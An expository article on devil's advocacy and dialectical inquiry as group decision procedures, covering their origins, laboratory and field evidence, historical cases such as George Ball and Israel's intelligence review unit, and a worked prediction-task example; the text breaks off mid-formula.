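# Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in group decisions, and their use against machine arguments

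## How consensus, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry work

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry are procedures for testing a proposal before a group adopts it. In devil's advocacy, the group assigns a person or subgroup to criticise the proposal, and the critic need not offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, some members write a counter-proposal based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. An assumption here is a belief about the world that must hold for a proposal to succeed. Researchers usually compare both procedures with simpler ways of deciding. In the consensus approach, members talk freely until they find a decision that all can accept, and nobody is assigned to criticise. In the expert approach, an adviser gives the decision makers one recommendation, with no organised challenge to it.

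Most of the evidence comes from management research. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies in the fifty years after the first one appeared in 1969. More recently, researchers have used AI systems as critics and have had critics challenge answers produced by an AI.

### The trouble with early agreement

In Fjermestad's summary of the older research, groups that try to agree without any procedure tend to let a few members do most of the talking, settle on a choice before looking for alternatives, and examine ideas only lightly.

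The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of why this happens. He studied American foreign-policy disasters such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and blamed what he called groupthink, in which the wish to agree keeps a close-knit group from looking realistically at other courses of action. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. *Groupthink Theory* lists seven defects that Janis saw in the resulting decisions, including surveying few alternatives, ignoring the risks of the preferred option, never reconsidering options rejected early, and making no plan for failure. One of his remedies was to appoint a different member as devil's advocate at each meeting.

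*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, reports that hundreds of publications cite the theory but only tens present any data. It also notes that most of the studies in an earlier review gave the theory only partial support. This does not necessarily undermine the procedures, because the failings on Fjermestad's list can occur even in a group of near-strangers. The experiments mostly used students, often in randomly drawn teams, who would have had little of the closeness that worried Janis. If devil's advocacy helps such teams, it probably does something other than cure groupthink.

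Another problem can arise even when nobody is eager to agree. People can sincerely argue about a plan for hours without mentioning the belief the whole plan depends on, because they all share that belief.

### From the Church and from Hegel

Devil's advocacy takes its name from an office of the Catholic Church. Pope Sixtus V created the position in the late sixteenth century, according to *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in a CIA journal. The holder, a church lawyer, argued against candidates for sainthood by looking for weaknesses in the evidence and trying to show that the reported miracles were frauds. Management researchers kept the basic role: a devil's advocate criticizes a proposal out of duty and does not have to offer an alternative.

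Dialectical inquiry has a more academic origin. C. West Churchman, a philosopher of management, described several systems of inquiry and named each after a philosopher. The Hegelian system starts with a thesis, opposes it with an antithesis based on a conflicting worldview, and works towards a synthesis that keeps what was sound in each. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) turned this into a technique for company planners and tried it in a firm. Mason held that any planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions, so that managers can reconsider them, and suggest new, more relevant ones. A critic who only finds fault can expose assumptions without suggesting new ones.

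Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, recounts how Mason demonstrated his central idea by taking a company's ordinary operating figures and showing that each could support either of two opposed plans. If that is so, arguing over the figures will settle little, because the two sides interpret them through different assumptions. *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* claims, as the underlying principle, that a person can only come to understand an issue by "witnessing the strongest possible kind of debate" on it. The experiments test a more modest claim, that people who go through such a debate then make better decisions.

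The technique was meant for ill-structured tasks, problems with no agreed goal, method or single correct answer. *Assumptional Analysis*, which was written to make Mason's approach more systematic, addresses the same kind of task. Simko gives the example of a company whose market share keeps falling. If the directors reorganise the firm to cut costs when the real trouble is low morale among the sales staff, they have solved the wrong problem. By contrast, a standard algorithm can find the cheapest way to ship goods from known factories to known customers, so a debate would add nothing.

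### The procedures step by step

The details below come from experiments and teaching exercises of the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. The natural group size is four, which Chanin and Simko (1991) used for both students and managers in *The Boundaries Extended*.

In the **expert approach**, an adviser writes a plan and the decision makers read it. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this as the traditional arrangement in companies, where strategic decisions rest on analyses and proposals from staff experts. In the paper's experiment, participants worked on a company case and received the advice either in writing or on videotape. Nobody argues against the adviser's plan, so the decision makers can choose as soon as they have read it.

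**Consensus approach.** Simko gave groups slightly modified written instructions from an earlier experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues. There are no subgroups. Each member first prepares recommendations alone, along with the assumptions and facts behind them. Members then present these to each other and discuss them until everyone can accept a common set as logical and feasible, even if nobody likes all of it. The group then fills in its only form, which lists the final recommendations and assumptions.

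The instructions are stricter than the word "consensus" suggests. Members should resist pressure to give way unless there is a logical reason to, treat differences of opinion as useful, and regard early agreement as suspect. They should check that people who recommend the same thing do so for the same or compatible reasons. So a consensus group in these experiments has instructions on how to decide. Simko's separate control groups had none, and Fjermestad's list of failings describes those control groups.

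In **devil's advocacy**, one subgroup offers a proposal and the other probes every element of it. Roberto (2001), in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, describes the version that students practise at Harvard Business School this way. Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, divide the procedure into four steps: the planners develop a plan, they present it at a briefing, the managers criticise it, and a final plan follows. The critics respond directly to the proposal after hearing it, and they produce a list of its faults.

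**Dialectical inquiry.** Here too the group splits in two, but both subgroups end up with a plan. Simko's instructions run as follows.

1. The first subgroup writes down its recommendations, with all the key assumptions, facts and data that support them.
2. The second subgroup waits. It may talk over the problem in the meantime, but it starts on its own plan only when the first subgroup's list of assumptions arrives. It then works out counter-recommendations from contrary assumptions, using the same data.
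3. Each subgroup presents its case to the other, aloud and in writing.
4. The two debate both the recommendations and the assumptions.
5. They agree on which assumptions have survived, and add any new ones that came up in the debate.
6. From the surviving assumptions the whole group develops its recommendations, and it records them on a final form.

In the last two steps, the group settles what it believes about the world and only then decides what to do. It does not vote for one plan or the other, so the final decision may resemble neither.

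Simko's instructions also contain competing aims. Simko describes each side as "trying to win the debate", then a few lines later asks both sides for a list of assumptions that both can accept. In a passage that Simko quotes, Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff, who developed Mason's method further, wrote that the debate should show why each side sees the situation as it does, and that neither side needs to convince the other. Groups may behave rather differently depending on which description of the debate they follow.

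Researchers have also varied the procedure in other ways. In Chanin and Shapiro's version, three members playing vice presidents drew up three conflicting plans from the same data and defended them to a fourth, who played the president. Another group of experiments has no debate. Each participant reads a plan with either a critique of it or a counter-plan, then decides alone. Fjermestad calls this passive participation and says the results depend partly on whether participation is passive or active.

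The management researcher Richard Cosier pointed out in 1981 that dialectical inquiry requires somebody to specify an alternative course of action, while devil's advocacy does not. This difference holds across all these variations. Cosier thought a group might get the benefits of examining its assumptions without an alternative. If so, preparing a counter-plan is wasted work. The case for preparing one is that the group has something to turn to if the first plan collapses, and that the opponents have to work out what the firm should do if the first plan's assumptions are wrong, which is harder than saying that they might be.

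### An invented example: the second factory

Suppose a firm makes water pumps in one factory and sells every pump it makes. The head of planning proposes a second factory that would cost £40 million and open in two years. The plan depends on three assumptions: demand will grow by 8 per cent a year, the new factory will make each pump for £90, and no rival will add capacity before the factory opens.

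The assumption about rivals is false, because a competitor has already leased a site and will open a year earlier. Prices will then fall and the second factory will stand half idle. The only clue in the planning file is a note that two large customers have asked for one-year contracts instead of the usual three. The customers may be nervous about their own sales, or they may expect to have another supplier soon. The directors of production, finance, sales and research have to decide. The sales director has heard a rumour about the competitor's site but has given it little weight.

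Under the expert approach, the directors read the head of planning's report. If it states the assumption about rivals, the sales director may notice it and remember the rumour, but nobody has the task of questioning the report. If the head of planning never thought about rivals, the report won't state the assumption, though its sales forecast will make no sense if a rival is about to open.

Under the consensus approach, each director first writes a recommendation alone, and the false assumption is most likely to come out at this stage. The sales director might connect the rumour with the short contracts and recommend a delay. The group would then explore the disagreement, as the instructions require. But all four directors are working from the same file, and they may all assume that there are no rivals. If they do, they will all recommend the factory and find that their reasons match, so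 checking those reasons will not expose the false assumption they share.

Devil's advocacy makes the group more likely to find the plan's flaw, because two of the directors now have to look for one. If, for example, production and research write the plan, finance and sales attack it. A good critic can expose a tension between two of the plan's assumptions without knowing about the leased site, by asking why nobody else would build if demand is going to grow by 8 per cent a year. The critics may never ask this, though. A finance director will probably question the £90, and the directors may spend the meeting on the price of steel. The planners then answer the objections they heard by trimming the budget and adding a reserve, and they build the factory.

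In dialectical inquiry, the second pair receives the three assumptions in writing and reverses them, so that demand will stay flat, pumps will cost more than £90, and a rival will open first. They then build a counter-plan in which the firm doesn't build a factory, adds a night shift at the old one, and offers the large customers a discount for signing three-year contracts now. No other procedure makes anyone argue from the premise that a rival will open first. To defend their plan, the pair must look for evidence that a rival is coming, and the note about the contracts is in the file for them to find.

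Dialectical inquiry can still fail. If production and research did not write down their belief about rivals, the other pair has nothing to reverse unless they notice the gap. The method works on listed assumptions, and the most dangerous ones are often those that nobody thinks to list. Reversing the assumptions can also cause trouble. Two of the three original assumptions were true, so the counter-plan is wrong about demand and cost. Once its opponents show this, the group may reject the whole counter-plan, including the part that was right. The fifth step, where the group asks which assumptions have survived, protects against this only if the group considers them one at a time.

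### What the studies measure

Researchers judge these procedures by several outcomes, and a procedure can do well on one and badly on another.

Researchers usually measure *quality of assumptions* and *quality of recommendations* with ratings. In the experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, teachers and researchers of management read what each group had written and scored the two separately. This makes sense because the directors could identify the rival correctly and still choose a foolish response. Chanin and Simko object that such ratings are subjective, and they prefer a computer simulation in which teams run competing firms. A simulation produces objective figures such as return on investment, but interpreting the results still requires judgement. Chanin and Simko compared how much groups budgeted for plant and for research, and took higher spending as a sign of better long-term planning,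 but in the pump example the group that spends most on plant makes the wrong decision.

*Critical re-evaluation* is how far members think the process made them re-examine their first ideas. Simko measured it by asking members, just after the process, to rate two statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The first was that the process had made the group re-examine its initial assumptions and recommendations. The second was that it had uncovered valid assumptions and recommendations that the group had not considered at the start. Members who were told to list the surviving assumptions can hardly deny that they re-examined some, so a high score for dialectical inquiry partly confirms that they followed the instructions.

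*Acceptance* is members' willingness to stand behind the decision. Simko calls it commitment, and asked members whether they felt committed to, and satisfied with, their group's recommendations and assumptions. *Satisfaction*, as a separate measure, is whether members enjoyed working together and would do so again. Both matter to a firm whose directors must carry out the decision and keep working together, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether the factory is a good idea.

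*Time* is the simplest measure. Chanin and Shapiro limited their three-plan debate to 75 minutes after the members had prepared their individual plans: 12 minutes to present the plans, 12 to discuss them, 6 to reach a joint decision and 45 to work out the final one. Roberto advises managers to reserve the conflict procedures for ill-structured decisions and use consensus for routine ones, partly because consensus is quicker.

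### Conflict over ideas and conflict between people

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both create disagreement on purpose, and disagreement comes in two kinds. What researchers call cognitive conflict is a difference of opinion about the task, as in "your £90 leaves out the cost of shipping". Affective conflict is personal friction between people, as in "you always hide the real costs".

Roberto notes that conflict over ideas and personal conflict usually rise together, and that managers find it hard to encourage the first without the second. In his summary of the research, conflict over ideas tends to improve the decision, while personal conflict reduces members' commitment to it and their satisfaction with the group. In *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making*, Amason (1996) presents evidence from two samples that conflict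 has contradictory effects of this sort on decision quality, consensus and acceptance.

Some researchers have tried to remove the friction from the debate. Simko tested a variant called dialectical exchange, in which the two subgroups swap plans before the debate and each argues for the other's. Members are defending a plan they did not write, so it is hard for them to take attacks on it personally. The subgroups exchange their recommendations but not their lists of assumptions, so each must work out what the other's plan takes for granted.

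### Assigned and sincere dissent

Assigned dissent, which the literature also calls "contrived", is raised because a person's role requires it. Sincere dissent, also called "authentic" or "genuine", comes from someone who holds the opposing view and was not asked to argue it.

The procedures differ in whether dissent is assigned or sincere, though their descriptions tend to hide this. Devil's advocacy assigns dissent by definition. Dialectical inquiry does the same in the laboratory, where the second subgroup is assigned to write the counter-plan. Under consensus, all dissent is sincere, but there may not be any. Companies cannot count on sincere opponents either. Chanin and Simko doubt that a firm will often have people willing to attack a planning idea "in terms of complete contradiction", as dialectical inquiry requires.

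Social psychologists have thought more seriously than management researchers about whether the difference matters. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a social psychologist's article in Spirituality & Health, opens with the warning that playing the devil's advocate can lead to bad decisions. In the pump firm, for example, if the sales director believes the rumour and speaks against the factory unprompted, the others learn that a colleague who knows the market is alarmed. If the director makes the same speech in the role of critic, they can't tell whether the alarm is real and may discount everything the director says.

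An assigned critic may also believe the criticism. The directors might give the role to a colleague who already thinks the factory is a mistake, and the definitions do not settle what to call this. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) varied role and belief separately. They first asked participants individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. They then formed three-person groups whose members agreed or differed, and told one member of some groups to play devil's advocate.

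## Field evidence from companies, governments and the Catholic Church

Greitemeyer and colleagues could decide who played the critic and check what that person believed. Nobody has that control in a company or a cabinet, where the critic is whoever is available, such as an executive who already disagrees, a worried official or an officer posted to the job. But real cases show what happens to criticism when money, careers or lives depend on the decision. Much of its effect depends on whether the critic can see the evidence behind the proposal, whether the critic is independent of the people who wrote it, and whether a decision-maker has to reply.

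### Planning exercises

Top executives at RMK Abrasives, the company in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, were already divided before Mason arrived. Simko describes two groups with almost completely contrary views of the firm and how to manage it. Each had its own plan for a decision on which the firm's survival depended. No technical study could have shown which plan was better, because both rested on many assumptions, many of them unstated, that nobody could have verified in the time left.

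Mason interviewed both groups and wrote down what each seemed to assume. He then brought them together and showed the lists on a display board, with each assumption beside its opposite. The executives knew they disagreed, but they had thought the dispute was about the figures, and neither group had fully worked out its own position. Mason showed that the figures fitted either plan, then asked the executives to write a new plan that incorporated both, which they did. Both groups felt they had examined their course of action better than usual.

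The opponents at RMK sincerely disagreed. The firm already had two plans, so Mason did not have to ask anyone to invent a counter-plan, and he showed each side what it was assuming. The later experiments assigned people to act as opponents, so they test something rather different from the case that inspired them. RMK also offered unusually good conditions for criticism, because both sides had the same figures and the decision-makers heard the debate. However, Mason chose the assumptions, presented both cases and reported the outcome himself. The executives also had reason to be pleased with a meeting that ended a deadlock, whether or not the new plan was any good.

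The exercise at the US Census Bureau was much larger and did not start from two opposing camps. *The Application of Behavioral and Philosophical Technologies to Strategic Planning* describes two and a half years of work in the 1970s with about 120 volunteers, from secretaries to the Director. Mitroff and colleagues asked each of them to write a scenario of what the Bureau should be like in 2000, ignoring present constraints. Most people find this hard, so the researchers added psychological exercises and lectures on the philosophy of inquiring systems to make participants notice the unconscious assumptions they brought to planning.

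The researchers sorted people into groups to produce disagreement, using a statistical method developed by Ralph Kilmann. The method determined who should work with whom on which ideas, based on questionnaire answers about the tasks and colleagues people preferred. Several of the resulting groups wrote reports on the future. Once the groups and the project directors felt the reports differed significantly, each group sent representatives to an executive group, which combined the themes into one report for the Bureau's executive staff and outside advisory committees.

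This is an ingenious way to get disagreement without asking anyone to pretend. People who think alike can develop their view together before they have to defend it. But the design's only check is that the reports should differ, which shows only that the procedure produced variety. It would take more than twenty years to find out whether a plan for 2000 was any good, and executives can listen to a presentation without changing what they do.

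The Bureau's leadership evidently thought the collaboration worthwhile. Vincent Barabba, who was Director for part of the 1970s and again from 1979, wrote a book about the 1980 census with Mitroff and Mason. *A Critical Application* (Barabba and Mitroff, 2014) still used the Bureau as an example three decades later. Barabba's continued work with the researchers is some evidence that the collaboration was valuable, although he co-wrote both accounts with them.

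James Emshoff and Mitroff turned Mason's approach into a routine that can start from a company's existing strategy. Emshoff and Finnel reported a company case in 1978 under the name "strategic assumptions analysis", and *On Strategic Assumption-Making* (Mitroff and Emshoff, 1979) also illustrated the method with an actual case. Simko describes four phases. Managers first work backwards from their strategy to the assumptions it needs. They then negate each assumption and re-examine the data to see whether a counter-strategy would fit. Next they pool all the strategies, review the combined assumptions and list the acceptable ones. Finally they choose the best strategy that the list supports.

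The third phase includes a rating of how important and how certain each assumption is, which Mason's study lacked. This is probably the most useful addition. The directors of the invented pump firm would have rated it vital that no rival would build first. Then, having to say how sure they were, they would have found that they had no evidence for it.

Mason and Mitroff used a similar procedure in 1979 with a company they disguised as "Majestic Metals". Its managers formed groups, identified their assumptions and debated them, first within each group and then between groups, before agreeing on a synthesis. The researchers concluded that the managers had based their decision on the broadest possible knowledge of the available data. Simko also mentions a 1977 study by Nystrom of how university faculty decide on personnel matters. As in the RMK case, success in these studies generally meant that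 someone involved thought the process had gone well.

Such judgements also need caution because of how the organisations came to be studied. Mason and Mitroff wrote that their studies often began "at the point of disillusionment with traditional problem solving or planning technologies". Organisations at that point have usually tried the obvious things and may welcome almost any new approach. They are also likely to be stuck on problems where opinion is already divided, which gives a structured debate the most disagreement to draw on. Directors who all agree on a bad plan have no reason to hire a consultant to organise a debate.

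### The dispute between Cosier and Mitroff and Mason

The field studies measured success by the opinions of participants or researchers. They also had no control groups and reported no statistics, as Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro (1984) pointed out in *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies*. Their criticism carries some weight because they supported dialectical methods themselves. Cosier and two co-authors had made much the same complaint in 1978 in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*. They accepted that people reacted well to the technique, but said nobody had shown that it improved performance or made plans more effective.

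In the title of a 1981 article, Cosier asked whether dialectical inquiry was "a case of premature acceptance". RMK illustrates the difficulty. An outsider interviewed the executives carefully, they saw their assumptions in writing for the first time, they met the other side in an orderly setting, and they had a deadline. Any of these might have produced the new plan without a clash between plan and counter-plan. To find out, one would need similar firms that got the interviews and the list of assumptions but no opposing plan, and others that got an ordinary critic. Even ten successful cases can't separate these influences if all of them combine the same ingredients.

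Mitroff and Mason objected to the experiments on two grounds, according to Cosier (1981) in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry*. They held that policy and planning are largely metaphysical, so ordinary scientific experiments cannot study them, and that the experimenters had not properly put the dialectical approach into practice. Mitroff and Mason (1982), in *Business Policy and Metaphysics*, meant by "metaphysical" that managers have to go beyond direct experience and settle questions about the nature of the world in which their firm operates. For example, a company deciding what business it is in cannot check its answer against a known correct one.

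Mitroff developed the point in a 1982 passage that Simko quotes. The method was meant to help interested parties learn through heated debate and invent options that nobody had listed, not to pick the best option from a given set. Mitroff stressed that these must be real parties and "not naive subjects". Once the list of options was reasonably complete, he was willing to leave the choice between them to experimental methods.

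The complaint about the experiments is much the better of these two replies. In several of Cosier's early studies, participants read conflicting plans alone, without a debate. Chanin and colleagues also doubted that conflict between members of a group could be compared with conflict inside one person's head. If the benefit comes from people having to defend their assumptions against someone who rejects them, finding that two conflicting documents do little good doesn't show whether debate helps. Mitroff and Bonoma, in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, argued more generally that an experiment is only as powerful as its basic assumptions are clear.

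Planning can be studied by experiment, despite the claim that it cannot. Mitroff and Mason said that their method helped managers, which is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it requires a comparison, whatever one thinks of metaphysics. Researchers can even count the new options that a method produces. A large company could randomly assign some divisions to debate a counter-plan and others to simply list their assumptions, then ask outside judges how many new options each produced. This would be slow and expensive, but it would involve real managers with real problems.

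Cosier answered that planning needs controlled experiments, and suggested that the refusal to accept unfavourable results might reflect a general wish to dismiss experimental evidence. Simko quotes him asking where medicine would be if it had dismissed all research without "real" subjects in "real" settings. The comparison is partly fair, but medicine also tests drugs on people who have the illness before doctors prescribe them.

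According to Fjermestad, the field studies favour dialectical inquiry and the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Fjermestad also notes a difference that neither side of the debate emphasised, which is that the field studies involved managers who led their organisations and the experiments had no such leadership. At RMK, for example, the people who heard the argument could act on it the next morning.

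### The Church's Promoter of the Faith

A standing critic has to keep objecting to proposals among the same colleagues for years, whereas a planning exercise ends when the consultants leave. Management writers also disagreed about whether devil's advocates improve top-level decisions at all, and Schwenk (1984) set out their contrasting views in *Devil's Advocacy in Managerial Decision-Making*.

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic Church official whose formal title was Promoter of the Faith. The office, which lasted for centuries, dates from 1587, although a similar officer appears in a canonisation under Leo X (pope from 1513 to 1521). An opponent, popularly called God's advocate, argued for the candidate. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia* of 1911, the Promoter examined all the documents in a case, and the case could not proceed until someone had satisfactorily answered the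 Promoter's objections.

The Promoter saw the whole file, did not work for the candidate's supporters, and could hold up the process by asking a question. Few later devil's advocates have had anything like these advantages. Everyone knew that the objections came with the job and that the Promoter might privately revere the candidate. This mattered less than it would in a business meeting, because the other side had to answer the objection whether or not anyone believed the Promoter meant it.

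In 1983 John Paul II reduced the power of the devil's advocate and changed the role, though people often say he abolished it. A Promoter of the Faith, also called the Prelate Theologian, still exists, while a Promoter of Justice now checks the accuracy of the inquiry into a candidate's life. John Paul II went on to canonise 482 people, far more than any pope before him. Weakening the devil's advocate may have contributed to this rise, but the same reform also reorganised the whole procedure and lowered the number of miracles required, and the pope plainly wanted more saints from more countries. Any of these other factors could account for much of the rise. There is also no independent way to tell whether the extra canonisations were mistakes.

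The best-known later episode concerns Mother Teresa, whom the Church beatified in 2003. Church officials interviewed the writer Christopher Hitchens, an atheist who had published a fierce attack on her. He was a witness, though retellings tend to cast him as the devil's advocate, a joke he enjoyed himself. He was certainly independent and sincere, but he held no office, could not call for the documents and had no power to delay the proceedings. The Church was free to use or ignore his testimony. The old arrangement was almost the reverse, since the devil's advocate had formal powers but objected because his office required it.

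### George Ball and the Vietnam War

George Ball was Under Secretary of State, the second-ranking official in the State Department, when Lyndon Johnson's government was deciding how far to enter the war in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a memorandum of more than sixty pages to the secretaries of state and defence and the national security adviser, questioning whether the assumptions underlying American policy in Vietnam were valid. Five years later, Mason would also begin by questioning assumptions. Johnson did not read the memorandum until early 1965.

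James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy at the State Department and the White House, gave the classic account of what followed in a 1968 *Atlantic* article. Thomson wrote that once Ball began to express doubts, the others encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him from time to time to speak his piece. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, his colleagues could feel that they had given the other side a hearing, and the escalation continued. Janis drew on this story for his account of how groups tame their dissenters.

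In his memoirs, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), Ball explained that Johnson had proposed the label "devil's advocate" so that outsiders who heard of Ball's opposition would not think the government divided. It annoyed Ball that academic writers later took his long effort to get the country out of Vietnam for a stylised exercise. His dissent was sincere and nobody had assigned it, but the label his colleagues gave him made it easier to treat his opposition as part of the routine.

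Notes published by the State Department show that Johnson did hear Ball's objections. They record a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, called to discuss a proposal from Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, for a large increase in troops. Johnson asked whether anyone opposed it, questioned Ball at some length, and had the group return that afternoon to hear his case. Ball said that the United States could not win and should accept its losses, but he also promised to support the president if the decision went against him. At one point Johnson complained that Ball had pointed out the dangers without really proposing another course.

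The complaint was not entirely fair, because in early July Ball had sent Johnson a paper that proposed limiting the commitment and seeking a compromise. But it shows how a decision maker can dismiss a critic who has only objections. In practice, Ball's alternative probably meant letting South Vietnam fall to the Communists, and a president who found that unacceptable could easily see it as no alternative at all.

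Johnson may already have decided by then. Four days before the meeting, Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, had cabled McNamara that Johnson intended to go ahead with the extra battalions. Ball had access to the evidence and to the president, but he was a subordinate who had promised loyalty in advance, and Johnson was obliged to hear his arguments but not to answer them. Johnson announced the increase on 28 July, and Ball left the government the next year.

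One can't conclude that the label caused the failure, because Ball might have lost the argument without it. McNamara, the secretary of state and the military chiefs all disagreed with him, and Johnson feared the political damage of losing a war. The case does show how a role turns into a ritual. Colleagues come to expect the critic's turn to speak, and they begin to treat hearing the objection as proof that they have considered it.

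### Israel's review unit

Egypt and Syria's attack on 6 October 1973 surprised Israel, although Israeli intelligence had plenty of information about their preparations. Analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the means to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They took the troop movements for exercises. A state commission under the judge Shimon Agranat recommended, among other things, that Israel have more than one centre of intelligence assessment. Military intelligence also set up a small review unit to argue against its own analysts. The unit's nickname is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

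Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division in Israeli military intelligence, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The unit's experienced officers criticised the division's papers, wrote opposing ones, and wrote about drastic changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memoranda went directly to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers, so the analysts they criticised could not block them. Kuperwasser thought highly of the arrangement, but he was hardly a neutral judge, having run the division the unit criticised.

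On paper, this is one of the best-designed systems for internal criticism in any government. The officers had access to secret material and could bypass their immediate superiors, but their readers had no duty to reply.

Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. The Israeli army's own inquiries, whose findings it published in February 2025, described a belief much like the one of 1973. Commanders had thought for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war, and that they would get a warning if this changed. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack across the border but judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the review unit wrote memoranda questioning the prevailing view in the weeks before the attack. If those reports are right, the unit did its job, and the failure was in not changing deployments in response.

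A sincere dissenter did no better. In November 2023, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in *The New York Times* that an analyst in the signals intelligence unit had warned in July that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the captured plan. A colonel praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The warning was specific, supported by evidence and plainly sincere, but the colonel had no obligation to show why it was wrong.

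One disaster, even one this large, doesn't show that the unit is worthless. Nobody outside the service knows how many of its warnings in the preceding fifty years improved an assessment, or how many were false alarms. A unit whose job is to contradict will eventually be right about almost any surprise, but its readers have to decide at the time which of its papers to believe.

### Devil's advocacy in American intelligence

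The 1973 war also surprised American analysts and led them to devil's advocacy, as the title of the CIA journal article on the practice indicates. Interest grew again after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraqi weapons. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis "as appropriate". The law created a duty to have critics, though "as appropriate" left much discretion, and it did not require policymakers to answer those critics.

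The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of analytic techniques, lists devil's advocacy as a way to challenge a single strongly held view. The analyst builds the best possible case for an alternative explanation, which management researchers would consider partly dialectical inquiry. Successes credited to "devil's advocacy" in intelligence may therefore be partly due to the alternative explanation, so they are not straightforward evidence for the management version.

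Critics who are heard can also be wrong. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan, officials had a separate team review the evidence that he was there. Peter Bergen reports in *Manhunt* (2012) that its members put the chance at 40 to 60 per cent, lower than the estimates of many of the CIA's own analysts. Barack Obama ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was in the house. The reviewers may still have done good work, because 50 per cent can be a sensible estimate for something that turns out to be true. But if Obama had called off the raid and the truth had come out later, the same review would have become a standard example of the harm that assigned critics do.

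People mostly tell stories about devil's advocates when someone warned of a disaster and nobody acted, which is why Ball and the Israeli unit are famous. People rarely write about the many meetings in which the group rightly ignored a mistaken critic, or in which a critic improved a plan that then worked. So we can't learn from these cases how often the role becomes a ritual. To find out, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without a critic, using a large sample chosen without regard to outcome.

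Intelligence agencies are well placed to test these techniques because they keep their assessments and can check them against events. Yet *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce, found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques they were teaching. In a small pilot review of intelligence publications, the report found that those using structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy, generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than those that did not. This is encouraging, but analysts choose when to use a technique, and may do so when they already suspect that the question has several answers. Considering more outcomes also doesn't necessarily make an assessment more accurate.

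RAND recommended controlled experiments to fill the gap. In 2017, Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence for twelve core techniques. For devil's advocacy, at least, he could draw on research from other fields, because management scholars had been running such experiments for four decades.

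## Experiments in which one person reads conflicting advice

In the early laboratory experiments, a student working alone read some figures and an adviser's report, sometimes with a critique or a rival report, and then made a series of predictions. Richard Cosier, who thought the field studies inconclusive, did much of this work, often with Charles Schwenk. Rank and office politics cannot affect the results of such an experiment. Each prediction also has a right answer, so researchers can measure accuracy instead of asking participants whether the process went well.

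### The prediction task

Psychologists had used the task since the 1950s to study how people learn from unreliable clues. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on it. In a typical experiment, a person sees a few cues, which bear on the answer without settling it, and predicts a number or a category. The person repeats this with many new cases and may be told the right answer after each one.

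Cosier and Schwenk gave the task a business setting. As Chanin and Shapiro describe it, students predicted a company's price/earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its earnings per share. They had three cues: the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), inventory turnover (how often the company sells and replaces its stock), and the ratio of debt to shareholders' equity. In tasks of this kind, the experimenter decides beforehand how much each cue matters and generates the right answers from a weighted sum:

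y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + e

Here y is the number to predict, the x's are the cues, the w's are their true weights, and e is a random error. The participants see the cues but not the weights. Some read only an expert's report on how to make the prediction. Others also read either a critique of the report, which represents devil's advocacy, or a counter-report, which represents dialectical inquiry. The expert's assumptions are beliefs about the weights, and the experimenter can control how accurate they are.

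### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each cue is the number of standard deviations by which a company lies above or below the average, and the three cues are unrelated. The true weights are 0.6 for the current ratio, 0.5 for inventory turnover and 0.3 for debt, and the error has a variance of 0.3. A y of 0 stands for a price/earnings ratio of 15, and each extra unit of y adds 5 to the ratio.

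The expert believes that debt pays for growth and appeals to investors. The report therefore gives debt a weight of 1.2, which is four times the correct value, though its other two weights are right. The counter-report assumes instead that debt frightens investors, and gives debt a weight of −0.6.

A company might be one standard deviation above average on the current ratio, average on turnover and two above average on debt. The true weights give 0.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.2, or a price/earnings ratio of 21. The expert's weights give 3.0, or a ratio of 30, and the counter-report's give −0.6, or a ratio of 12. With an error of −2, the actual ratio would be 19.

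A single company tells the experimenter little, so the usual score is the correlation between a participant's predictions and the actual answers over the whole series. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the answers, and 0 means that the two have nothing to do with each other. For someone who uses the weights v₁, v₂ and v₃, the expected score is

r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃) / (S × T)

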